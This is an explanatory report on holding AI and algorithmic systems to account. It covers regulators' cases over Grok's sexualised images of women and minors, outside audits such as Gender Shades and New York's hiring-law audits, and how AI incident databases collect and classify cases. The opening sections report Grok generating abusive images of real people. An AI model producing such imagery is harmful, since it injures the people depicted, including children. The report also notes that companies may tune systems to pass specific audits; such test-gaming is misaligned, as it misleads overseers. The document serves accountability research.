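|---|---|---|
| French prosecutors | 2 January | Searched X's Paris office in February; by March, suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value |
| Ofcom (UK) | 12 January | Still open; no provisional decision |
| California attorney general | 14 January | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later |
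| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | 15 January, when it widened an existing case | Issued findings in June |
| European Commission | 26 January | Still undecided in early December |
| Virginia and Oregon attorneys general | 23 November, when they sued | Both cases have only just begun |

Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest and blocked Grok temporarily in January.

After opening its case, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. It could therefore investigate Grok only as part of X. In February and March, its own researchers tested Grok on X with accounts and devices that Ofcom managed.

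On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that X had fixed a fault that let unverified accounts see pornography, but that this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case. Nine months in, this was the main repair Ofcom had announced from the investigation. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue.

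In the United States, Virginia and Oregon are suing Musk's companies under consumer protection law. Virginia accuses the companies of misleading the public about their safeguards and is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that both lawsuits draw heavily on investigative journalism. Virginia cites Grok's published instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean underage.

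xAI blames "bad actors" for misusing its tool and says it tightened protections promptly. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to create child abuse material, its first such lawsuit against a user (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Victims argue that the company is responsible, and three teenagers in Tennessee have sued (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). In September an abuse survivor alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to make new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). Musk has denied knowing of any naked images of minors made by Grok. In the filing for its stock market listing, SpaceX put the legal risk above €460 million, Clubic reported.

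### Enforce the old law or write a new one?

An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools and AI-generated child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban is part of the July amendment to the AI Act. Parliament and the member states added it to the Commission's November 2025 proposal after the Grok images appeared.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) doubts that Europe needed another rule. The Act already requires X to assess and reduce the risks of its service, but she points out that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, and that the Commission should stop platforms from leaving integrated services out of their reports.

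AI Forensics had also read X's reporting and noticed that X named generative AI as a significant source of risk without naming Grok. The omission still supports Vergnolle's criticism, although X could argue that it had covered the subject. A general remark about generative AI is a poor substitute for examining an image generator that X had built into its own platform.

Her argument for enforcing existing rules is convincing for the images on X, but less so for Grok's own website and app, where users made the most explicit material. AI Forensics concluded in January that the DSA did not cover the website and app, and Ofcom reached a similar view of xAI under British law. If regulators acted only against X, the company could move the same feature to a site outside their reach. The new ban in the AI Act can close that gap because the Act regulates AI systems as products, but only if authorities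 treat a general chatbot with weak safeguards as a nudification tool. Authorities have had only a few days to test this.

Slow enforcement is a problem under either law. The Commission took 31 months to reach preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. At that pace, it would reach preliminary findings on Grok in August 2028.

### How much credit does the research deserve?

The research did not start the official response. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) notes that France had already opened its investigation when the organisation published its count. Ofcom contacted X on the day the count appeared, and later attributed its case to "widespread reports". Women had already been complaining publicly to X about pictures of themselves, reporters had been writing about the pictures, and politicians had been demanding action.

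The two largest estimates came out on 22 January, more than a week after X's main restrictions, so they cannot have caused those restrictions. The Commission opened its formal case on 26 January, six days after AI Forensics had recommended an investigation of almost exactly that kind. But the Commission might well have opened the case without this research, because it had been preserving evidence since 8 January.

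It is easier to show what the research added to a scandal that was already under way. The counts made it hard for X to blame a few offenders who had outwitted its safeguards, as it could have done if the only evidence had been a few screenshots. AI Forensics also found that users needed only plain requests. Its repeat measurement gave the public an independent check on X's fixes within days, while on 15 January Ofcom could say only that X "has said" it had introduced new measures, and that this was welcome.

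The clearest contribution to legal action came later and mostly from journalists. Virginia has to prove that X's statements about its restrictions were misleading. Tests done after January, when X said it had fixed the problem, help with that. Reporters at Reuters and Wired ran such tests without internal access to the company.

The case was also unusually easy to study because Grok published its output under its own name on a public platform. Even so, Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into other AI-generated sexual images on the site. After the paywall and filters pushed users towards Grok's own app, where they could make images in private, outsiders could still show that the app produced abusive images but could no longer count them.

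## How often do outside audits change anything, and what makes the difference?

Nobody knows what share of outside audits lead to a change. The broadest evidence comes from Birhane and colleagues, who looked for the effects of 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and of audits by journalists, charities, law firms, regulators and consultants. They concluded that only some audits achieve what the auditors wanted, but gave no percentage.

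### What 341 studies led to

The reviewers drew the academic papers from computing conferences. They did not search journals such as Science and Nature, or economics and sociology journals, so they may have missed some influential audits. Outside academia, they picked established organisations and read those organisations' reports and websites.

The count included any change that followed directly from an audit, such as a redesigned algorithm, a new policy or a fine. It also included press coverage of a neglected harm, which makes it a generous measure. The evidence came from the audit reports and news stories.

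| Who did the audits | Examples | Results the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 341 papers | Often unclear; some press coverage, occasionally a change to the system |
| Journalists | ProPublica, The Markup | Regulatory action, lawsuits, changes to systems |
| Charities | American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Electronic Frontier Foundation | Court victories, moratoriums, abandoned systems |
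| Law firms | Foxglove, AWO, Luminos.Law | Reversed decisions and disclosed contracts from Foxglove, a non-profit; little visible from the commercial firms |
| Public bodies | Britain's data protection regulator, the US standards institute | Fines from the regulator, guidance from the institute |
| Consultants | ORCAA, Eticas, BABL AI | Mostly unclear |

Most of the academic audits measured a problem without asking anyone to act on the findings. Among papers that audited a product, model or algorithm, about a third of the abstracts mentioned "bias" and only 14% mentioned "accountability". Exceptions included an audit of the image collection 80 Million Tiny Images, which led to the collection's withdrawal.

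Charities more often wanted a particular remedy. In Idaho, the ACLU won an injunction that stopped the state from using an algorithm to cut support for people with developmental disabilities.

Birhane and colleagues judged journalists the most effective group, but the comparison favors journalists because it sets two newsrooms famous for their investigations against hundreds of ordinary conference papers. A fairer comparison would include all the stories about algorithms that nobody followed up. Newsrooms also tend to document their results well, while a paper's influence may take years to appear.

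Credit for a change is also hard to divide. The review lists the British government's 2020 decision to drop an algorithm that graded school-leavers among Foxglove's successes. Foxglove brought a legal challenge, but students were also protesting in the streets.

The review's sample ends in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. Later reviews are narrower, covering, for example, only the audits published under a single law, and there seems to be no comparable review of chatbot audits. This gap is serious because a chatbot's maker can block the exact prompts used in an audit while similar ones still work.

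### Gender Shades, before and after

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison began in May 2017. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three products that label a face as male or female, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (which sold its product as Face++). The test used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to balance sex and skin tone. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

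The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the error rate of the worst-served group minus that of the best-served group, in percentage points.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
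|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 |

IBM released a new version of its facial analysis software 66 days after the Gender Shades audit, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs after about six months. In 2018, software from Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not covered, had error rates similar to those of the other three companies a year earlier. Amazon's software mislabelled the gender of 31.4% of the darker-skinned women in the test and none of the lighter-skinned men.

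This pattern suggests that naming a company makes it act, but doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. The researchers tested only five companies and didn't choose them at random. Kairos had also responded publicly to Gender Shades without being named in it, so the audit had affected it too. The better evidence of cause is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates.

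Companies might also have tuned their software to pass this particular test. Raji and Buolamwini say nobody gave the companies the photographs between the two rounds, although the 2018 paper contained enough detail for someone to rebuild the collection.

IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. When outsiders repeated the audit, they found a rate of 16.97%, almost five times as high. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while the outsiders counted every answer. Without the repeat audit, IBM's figure might have become accepted.

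### Companies fixed what outsiders had tested

Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, used photographs of 80 celebrities to test systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019. Earlier audits had already named Microsoft and Amazon for errors in labelling sex, but no published audit had covered Clarifai. The researchers also tested tasks that the earlier audits had left out.

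| Gap between best-served and worst-served groups, in percentage points | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling sex | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Estimating age to within eight years | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |

Amazon had almost closed its gap in labelling sex within 14 months of the August 2018 test. The two tests used different photographs, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the change is too large to dismiss. Clarifai, which the earlier audits hadn't covered, had a gap of 19 points in the later test.

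However, Microsoft and Amazon still had gaps of about 29 points on age. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks that outsiders have publicly tested. Age is also harder to estimate, and both products made many more mistakes on it overall, which may explain part of the gap.

Clarifai's smaller gaps in the other two rows aren't much of an achievement, because a product that performs badly for everyone has little room for a gap between groups. It detected smiles correctly only 56% of the time, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

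A product with a smaller gap can also still do harm. Police can misuse accurate face recognition, and software that sorts everyone into male or female will misdescribe some transgender and non-binary people even if it scores well. In June 2020, during mass protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, at least for a time. Campaigners and politicians had been citing Gender Shades for two years by then, but the protests probably explain the timing.

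### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it, and notify applicants. It was the first law of its kind. Employers commission these audits themselves, but outsiders can check whether they publish them.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers from a job applicant's point of view. They found published audits for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices for 13 (about 3%).

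The students couldn't show that even one employer had broken the law, because the law covers an employer only if it relies entirely on a tool's score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can buy the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer may have no published audit because it doesn't use such a tool, thinks the law doesn't cover it, is still looking for an auditor, or is hiding an audit it completed.

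The paper calls this state of public ignorance "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but not the ones that don't.

The published audits also look suspiciously good, since nearly all of them reported selection ratios above 0.8, which meets the four-fifths rule. Vendors may have adjusted their tools to pass, or employers may have kept worse results private. Publishing a bad result wouldn't breach the law, which doesn't require a tool to pass, but it could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. A discrimination case can cost an employer far more than the city's maximum fine for a single continuing violation, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

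Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find by early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten. Some of the other companies may not hire in New York or may use software that the law doesn't cover, but those reasons are unlikely to explain such a low share.

### Who checked the city?

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, but it mostly waited for complaints. Applicants rarely know that software has scored them, so few complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

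The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints, and when the comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to complain about a hiring tool, only three reached the right place (all figures from STMicro's *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*). In an announcement reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller's office said the department struggled most when employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The students had also been unable to resolve such cases.

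The comptroller's staff could go further than the students because they could examine the department's own work. It isn't clear whether the students' study prompted the review. The city has committed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Several firms that advise employers have predicted tougher enforcement, but they profit when employers worry about it.

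The law changed some behaviour without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers stopped using the tools. This helps applicants only if the people who took over the screening are fairer than the software, and the law does not require audits of their decisions.

### What contracted auditors left out of the DSA reports

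The DSA's annual audits should avoid New York's main problem, because the Commission publishes a list of the platforms that must be audited. The first 19 reports came out at the end of 2024. The large accountancy firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote 17 of them.

The biggest gaps were where the Commission already suspected a breach. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* lists 14 provisions on which EY gave no opinion about Facebook, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. KPMG gave none on six provisions for TikTok. The auditors argued that the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the law, and points out that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. The auditors' caution is understandable, since a regulator could later contradict them and expose them to a lawsuit, but it leaves readers with no independent opinion on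 the duties most in doubt.

EY also agreed with Meta that it would not interpret the law. Where the DSA uses a vague word such as "promptly", EY checked Facebook against Meta's own definition, so Meta set part of the standard for its own audit.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the public reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling if a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a child. Facebook and Instagram's auditors accepted the age that users had typed in. YouTube's auditors said they had validated the system that separates children from adults, but gave no method or error rate.

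An auditor's candour could make a platform look worse. KPMG admitted that it couldn't tell whether TikTok's feed controls had worked throughout the year, because the system kept changing, and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. EY tested YouTube's by comparing recommendations before and after changing the settings, and YouTube passed. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the audit reports, so the confidential ones may contain better tests.

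### X replaces its auditor

X hired FTI Consulting, which did give opinions on the duties under investigation and was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. For the next round, published in November 2025, X hired BDO, which gave no conclusions where the Commission was investigating.

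Changing auditors is legal, and other European audit rules require it periodically to protect independence. AliExpress also changed its auditor that year. X may have had other reasons for replacing FTI, but any auditor that hopes to keep a client will have noticed the replacement.

### What contracted auditors can see

FTI's work also provides the best argument for contracted audits. X told FTI that it had assessed the risks arising from its use of data in a separate document, but then could not produce it. No outsider testing X with an account could have discovered that. Platforms must give DSA auditors access to all relevant data, and EY's staff inspected documentation and code for YouTube's recommendation system.

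The reports also disclose rules that outsiders would otherwise have to guess. Under the DSA, platforms must suspend people who frequently post obviously illegal content. EY's report shows that Facebook's threshold starts at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. Now that the threshold is public, a charity can challenge it without first having to prove that it exists.

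Access is of little use if the auditor doesn't ask the right question. The DSA requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. EY confirmed that Facebook and Instagram users could easily find and change their feed options. Campaigners had noticed that the choice did not last, so users had to keep making it. EY did not treat this as a problem, but Bits of Freedom, which had none of EY's access, won its case against Meta over it.

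Sometimes the same company faces both kinds of audit. HireVue, which sells video interview software, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its tools within limits that HireVue set. HireVue later said it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Birhane and colleagues note that critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings.

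AI developers are now making similar arrangements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside their companies and give them access like an employee's. It also reports that disputes over publication have already begun. Illinois will require the largest developers to commission annual outside audits of catastrophic risks from 2028.

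Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the people who pay for an evaluation from the people who carry it out, for example through a shared fund. They work for organisations with a stake in this market, but X's change of auditor supports their point, because an auditor has less reason to be lenient when the company can't replace it.

### Do the proposed conditions hold up?

Birhane and colleagues recommend that auditors name a specific target, make clear demands, work with the people affected and plan for what happens after the measurement. Their advice and the other cases suggest five conditions for success: a named target, a clear standard, repeated measurement, the involvement of affected people, and an authority able to act.

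| Condition | Gender Shades | Facebook housing advertisements | Students' study in New York | FTI's audit of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named target | Yes | Yes | 391 employers, but no proof that the law covered any of them | Yes |
| Clear standard | Yes, though not a legal one | Yes, a ban dating from 1968 | No, employers decided whether it applied | Disputed |
| Repeated measurement | Yes | Yes | No | No, X changed auditor |
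| Affected people involved | Not formally | Yes, civil rights groups sued | Students acted as applicants | None reported |
| Authority able to act | None needed | Housing department, Justice Department and courts | City department that relied on complaints | European Commission, still investigating |
| Result | Quick improvement on the tested task | Settlement after almost six years | No direct result known | X declined to follow the advice |

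Backing from an authority is neither necessary nor sufficient for an audit to change a company's behavior. The face analysis companies acted without being ordered to, while X resisted a critical auditor even though the Commission was investigating it.

The list leaves out how much a fix costs the company. For IBM, Microsoft and Face++, correcting the errors on darker-skinned women made the whole product more accurate, apparently in large part because they trained on more varied photographs. The same audit also covered their competitors, so customers could compare them. Facebook sold targeted advertising, and acting on the audit of its ads meant restricting the targeting. Publicity may be enough when a fix improves the product, but a court or regulator will probably have to force a company that stands to lose money.

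A clear standard seems to matter most when a company contests an audit. Facebook had little to argue about under the 1968 ban on housing discrimination, but ProPublica's audit of COMPAS led to a dispute over what fairness means. X could similarly dispute what counts as systemic risk, because the law sets no firm benchmark for it.

Repeating a measurement doesn't force anyone to act, but it makes a false promise harder to sustain, as Facebook found when ProPublica bought its second round of advertisements. It can also confirm an improvement, as AI Forensics did with its second count of Grok's images.

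In most courts, only someone who has suffered the harm can sue, so the ACLU needed people in Idaho whose support the state had cut. Affected people can also tell an auditor which errors hurt most, which the benchmark in Gender Shades could not show.

### The audits nobody follows up

The evidence for these conditions comes mainly from audits that people remember. An audit that changes nothing rarely gets a follow-up study or a news story, so reviewers who look for effects in reports and the press will mostly find successes.

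Studying only the audits that led to change can make a useless practice look effective. Suppose that 80 of 100 audits name a company, and that ten of the 100 lead to a change. If eight of those ten named a company, naming appears to explain their success. But eight of the 80 audits that named a company led to a change, and so did two of the 20 that didn't. Both rates are 10%, so naming made no difference, but finding that out requires looking at the unsuccessful audits too.

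The problem is worse for the first condition, because Birhane and colleagues define an audit as having a named target. Their sample can show whether more specific demands go with better results, but it can't be used to compare audits that had a target with studies that had none.

A better test would select audits when they are published, before anyone knows their effect, and check two years later whether the system changed, whether the company gave a reason, and whether similar companies changed too. The 341 papers would be a good place to start, because their publication dates are known and many of the products they examined have since been replaced or withdrawn.

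## How do AI incident databases collect and classify cases?

Incident databases start from events that somebody has already reported, usually in the news, so they can include harms that no auditor was looking for. Their contents depend on who or what screens those reports and by what criteria.

### Two editors and a queue

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, relies on people to send in news stories, court filings and company statements, even when they doubt that the event qualifies as an incident. An editor then opens a new case, adds the document to an existing one, or rejects it.

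The AI Incident Database lists only two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor. It credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, about half the collection, and the next named contributor with 93. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what one person finds and has time to enter.

By the end of July 2026 the numbering had reached Incident 1618. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 additions between November 2025 and January 2026 and another 148 between May and July. These counts are based on when editors added cases, not when the events happened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives yearly totals of 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Annual totals had stayed below 100 until 2022. Totals for past years can still change because editors keep adding older events.

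### A thousand news events a day

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and sort its cases. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the process:

1. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
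2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm. A larger one, GPT-4o, reads summaries of the rest and labels each an incident (actual harm), a hazard (plausible harm) or unrelated.
3. The models then label each article from its text, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe only a possible harm, an "incident" becomes a "hazard".
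4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, severity and type of harm. It works from three articles by highly ranked news outlets.
5. The software finds the ten most similar records already in the monitor, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

In November 2026 the OECD site listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. Stanford HAI reports that monthly incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. The AI Incident Database averaged about 30 a month in 2025.

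The monitor searches more widely, in many languages, but some of the difference may come from duplicates. It collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. A scandal that returns to the news when a trial opens could be counted again.

The monitor also writes its summary when it creates the record, so a mistake in the first reports can stay in the record. This process produced the summary that described all three million of Grok's sexualised images as non-consensual. The OECD publishes the model's reason for each label, so readers can check it. In one record, the model classed the funding and development of AI-enabled weapons as a hazard because nobody had reported any actual harm yet.

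### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also accepts submissions from the public. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident, which covers a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". The repository therefore counts as incidents some events that the OECD would call hazards.

AIAAIC's records have been less detailed than those of the AI Incident Database. Turri and Dzombak (2023), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared the fields in several collections and found that AIAAIC recorded the year of an event and the system's operator, while the AI Incident Database had fields for the start and end dates, the developer and the system's level of autonomy.

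The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT AI Incident Tracker takes 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database and classifies them with a language model. Because the tracker does not collect its own cases, a trend that both projects report is only one piece of evidence.

### One court filing, from report to record

Atherton and McGregor's guide for editors repeatedly uses the example of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors in a US bankruptcy case.

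When a news story about such a case arrives, the editor first saves it as a "report", keeping the wording but removing advertisements and menus. The editor then treats the report as evidence, deciding whether it describes an incident and whether the database already includes that incident.

The editor decides whether AI was implicated by asking if the same harm would probably have happened without it. AI doesn't have to be the only cause, so the motion qualifies even if a lawyer should have caught the errors. But if a company's AI programme leaks staff data through badly set passwords, the leak doesn't qualify, because the AI did nothing to cause it.

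An incident must also involve some harm. If the firm had caught the errors in a private draft, editors would normally treat them as a product fault. Once the firm filed the motion, the errors could burden the court and the other parties.

The editor then decides whether this is one incident or several. The motion is a single event, so any later articles, apology or court sanction would go into the same record. A faulty filing by another firm would be a new incident. Editors could call it a "variant" of the first only if it involved the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm. If they don't know which system either firm used, they would normally just link the two records.

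Editors must not guess who made the AI tool in an incident, even from the tool's popularity or a law firm's client list. This rule is fair to developers, but a search for one company's incidents will miss every case where nobody named the product.

Under the guide's rules, the finished record would look roughly like this if no source had named the tool:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | States that the firm's motion "Contained AI-Generated Legal Errors" |
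| Date | The day the firm filed the motion, not the day a newspaper reported it |
| Developer | No named company; at most "generative AI developers" |
| Deployer | Sullivan & Cromwell; law firms |
| Harmed parties | The bankruptcy court; the parties to the case |
| System | Generative AI; AI-assisted legal drafting |
| Description | One paragraph of about 500 characters |

The record has no score for how certain the cause is. Editors express doubt with words such as "allegedly" and "reportedly", and leave them out when an institution admits the event or a court establishes it. A researcher who counts rows in the downloaded database will lose that distinction.

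### Events without clear edges

Many AI harms lack the date, author and case number that a court motion has. Paeth and colleagues describe four recurring problems for database editors: unclear timing, repeated events, harm spread across society, and facts that nobody can establish.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why an incident can be hard to date. A discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against thousands of families. It isn't clear when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and the harm had no obvious end, because families fell into severe financial difficulty and some had their children taken into care. Editors could have opened a record for each family, but they recorded the scandal as one incident.

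Repeated events cause a similar difficulty. Several crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software have their own records, but another record covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Reports of such accidents often lack the technical details editors would need to separate them. A single entry can therefore represent one faulty court motion, more than a dozen fatal crashes or thousands of families in debt.

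The editors have added categories for these cases. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a review backlog that built up within two years of the launch, made up of reports that showed a danger but did not meet the criteria for an incident. The database now accepts these reports as "issues", and editors can record repeats with less work as "variants".

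The current guide allows a disinformation campaign to have its own entry, and a single deepfake within the campaign to have another if it has a separate date, victim or consequence. This makes individual cases easier to find, but anyone who adds up the entries will count some events twice.

Harm to society as a whole is the hardest to classify. Paeth and colleagues described a decision to include such cases in the database, citing Incident 348, in which YouTube reportedly recommended election fraud videos most to people who already doubted the result. Editors might well class a similar study of YouTube as an issue today, as they would the study of forty hospitals. They may therefore have applied different rules to older and newer records.

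The last problem is missing information. A company may have logs that it won't share, or the logs may be lost or destroyed. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system, either. Paeth and colleagues point out that compulsory reporting would not fill all these gaps. Their remedy is to label each technical claim "known" or "potential". An editor can then record an informed guess without presenting it as fact, and change the label to "known" if better evidence confirms it. But only one of the classification schemes uses these labels, and the basic record does not.

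### Classifying by cause and by harm

Some schemes classify incidents by what went wrong, and others by who or what was harmed. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes both kinds.

To classify an incident's causes under the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme, an annotator records what the system was supposed to do, which technology it used and what technical failure led to the harm. The scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classifies the harm itself, separating tangible harm, such as an injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms.

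MIT has two schemes for classifying incidents. The causal scheme classifies them by whether a person or the AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. The domain scheme sorts them into seven broad areas, such as discrimination or malicious use, and 24 narrower ones.

Engineers who want to prevent a repeat need a scheme that classifies incidents by cause, while legislators may care more about one that records who was hurt. Neither scheme can replace the other. A deepfake scam, for example, fits poorly into a list of technical failures because the software may have worked as designed.

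Classifying cases by hand is slow. When Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper, the database had more than 750 incidents, but annotators had applied the CSET scheme to only 214 and the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme to 188.

### Why two people label one case differently

Reasonable annotators could classify Sullivan & Cromwell's motion differently. Under MIT's causal scheme, one might blame the AI, which produced the errors, and another the people who filed them. Under the domain scheme, the annotator has to choose one category, though misinformation, overreliance on a machine and system failure are all defensible.

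Harm is also hard to label. Extra legal fees would count as tangible harm, while damage to confidence in the courts would be intangible, and one annotator may think that damage serious while another doubts that it happened. News reports often leave out the facts needed to settle such disagreements. The CSET team revised its definitions and examples several times, which reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it. Paeth and colleagues attribute some of the remaining disagreement to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences.

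### MIT's test of eight language models

MIT's tool uses a language model that can label all 1,600 incidents, which annotators had never done by hand. It reads every report attached to an incident and assigns the labels (AI Incident Database, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). It also rates the severity of ten types of harm, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Incident Tracker*).

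MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of whether incident labels assigned by AI models can be trusted. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents, using only the raw reports and the instructions given to the models, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels. The team compared these with the labels from eight models. Four were Anthropic's (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5), two were Google's (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), and the others were OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time.

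For unordered categories, the team counted exact matches. For ordered scales, it also used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the ratings) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative score means worse than chance.

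When only ten incidents are rated, a single rating can change kappa substantially. Suppose two people rate ten incidents on a four-level scale. The first gives five 2s and five 3s, and the second gives six 2s and four 3s. They agree on seven incidents and differ by one level on three. The average squared difference is 0.3, the average expected by chance is 0.5, and kappa is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.40. If the second person had given a 4 instead of a 3 to the one incident that the first person rated 2, they would still agree on seven incidents, but kappa would fall to 1 − 0.6/0.7 = 0.14.

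| What was labelled | Ratings | Agreement between the two reviewers | Models with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | 100 | Kappa 0.31, "fair" | Several matched or beat the reviewers' agreement |
| Risk level under the EU AI Act | 10 | Kappa 0.56, "moderate" | Four of the eight scored below zero |
| Cause | 30 | Measured by exact matches | All eight comfortably beat it |
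| Domain | 10 | Measured by exact matches | Most were close to it |
| Subdomain | 10 | Measured by exact matches | Those that fell short did so by about one incident |

Four models did worse than chance on the EU risk level: Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B. The team then asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning, especially where they had disagreed with the reviewers, and suggest clearer instructions. Using all five suggestions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on every scheme.

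This result is promising, but the test was weak. The team used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions and to measure the improvement, so the new instructions may suit those cases better than others. Matching the reviewers' level of agreement on severity also shows little, because they agreed only modestly with each other. The comparison also favours the models, because the reviewers' score compares two people's first attempts, while the models' scores compare their answers with labels that two people had discussed and corrected. A third reviewer would probably also have agreed better with those corrected labels than the first two did with each other.

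The models also differed in consistency. The team ran each model three times on every incident, and Opus 4.6 gave the same label 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5, though a consistent label can still be wrong.

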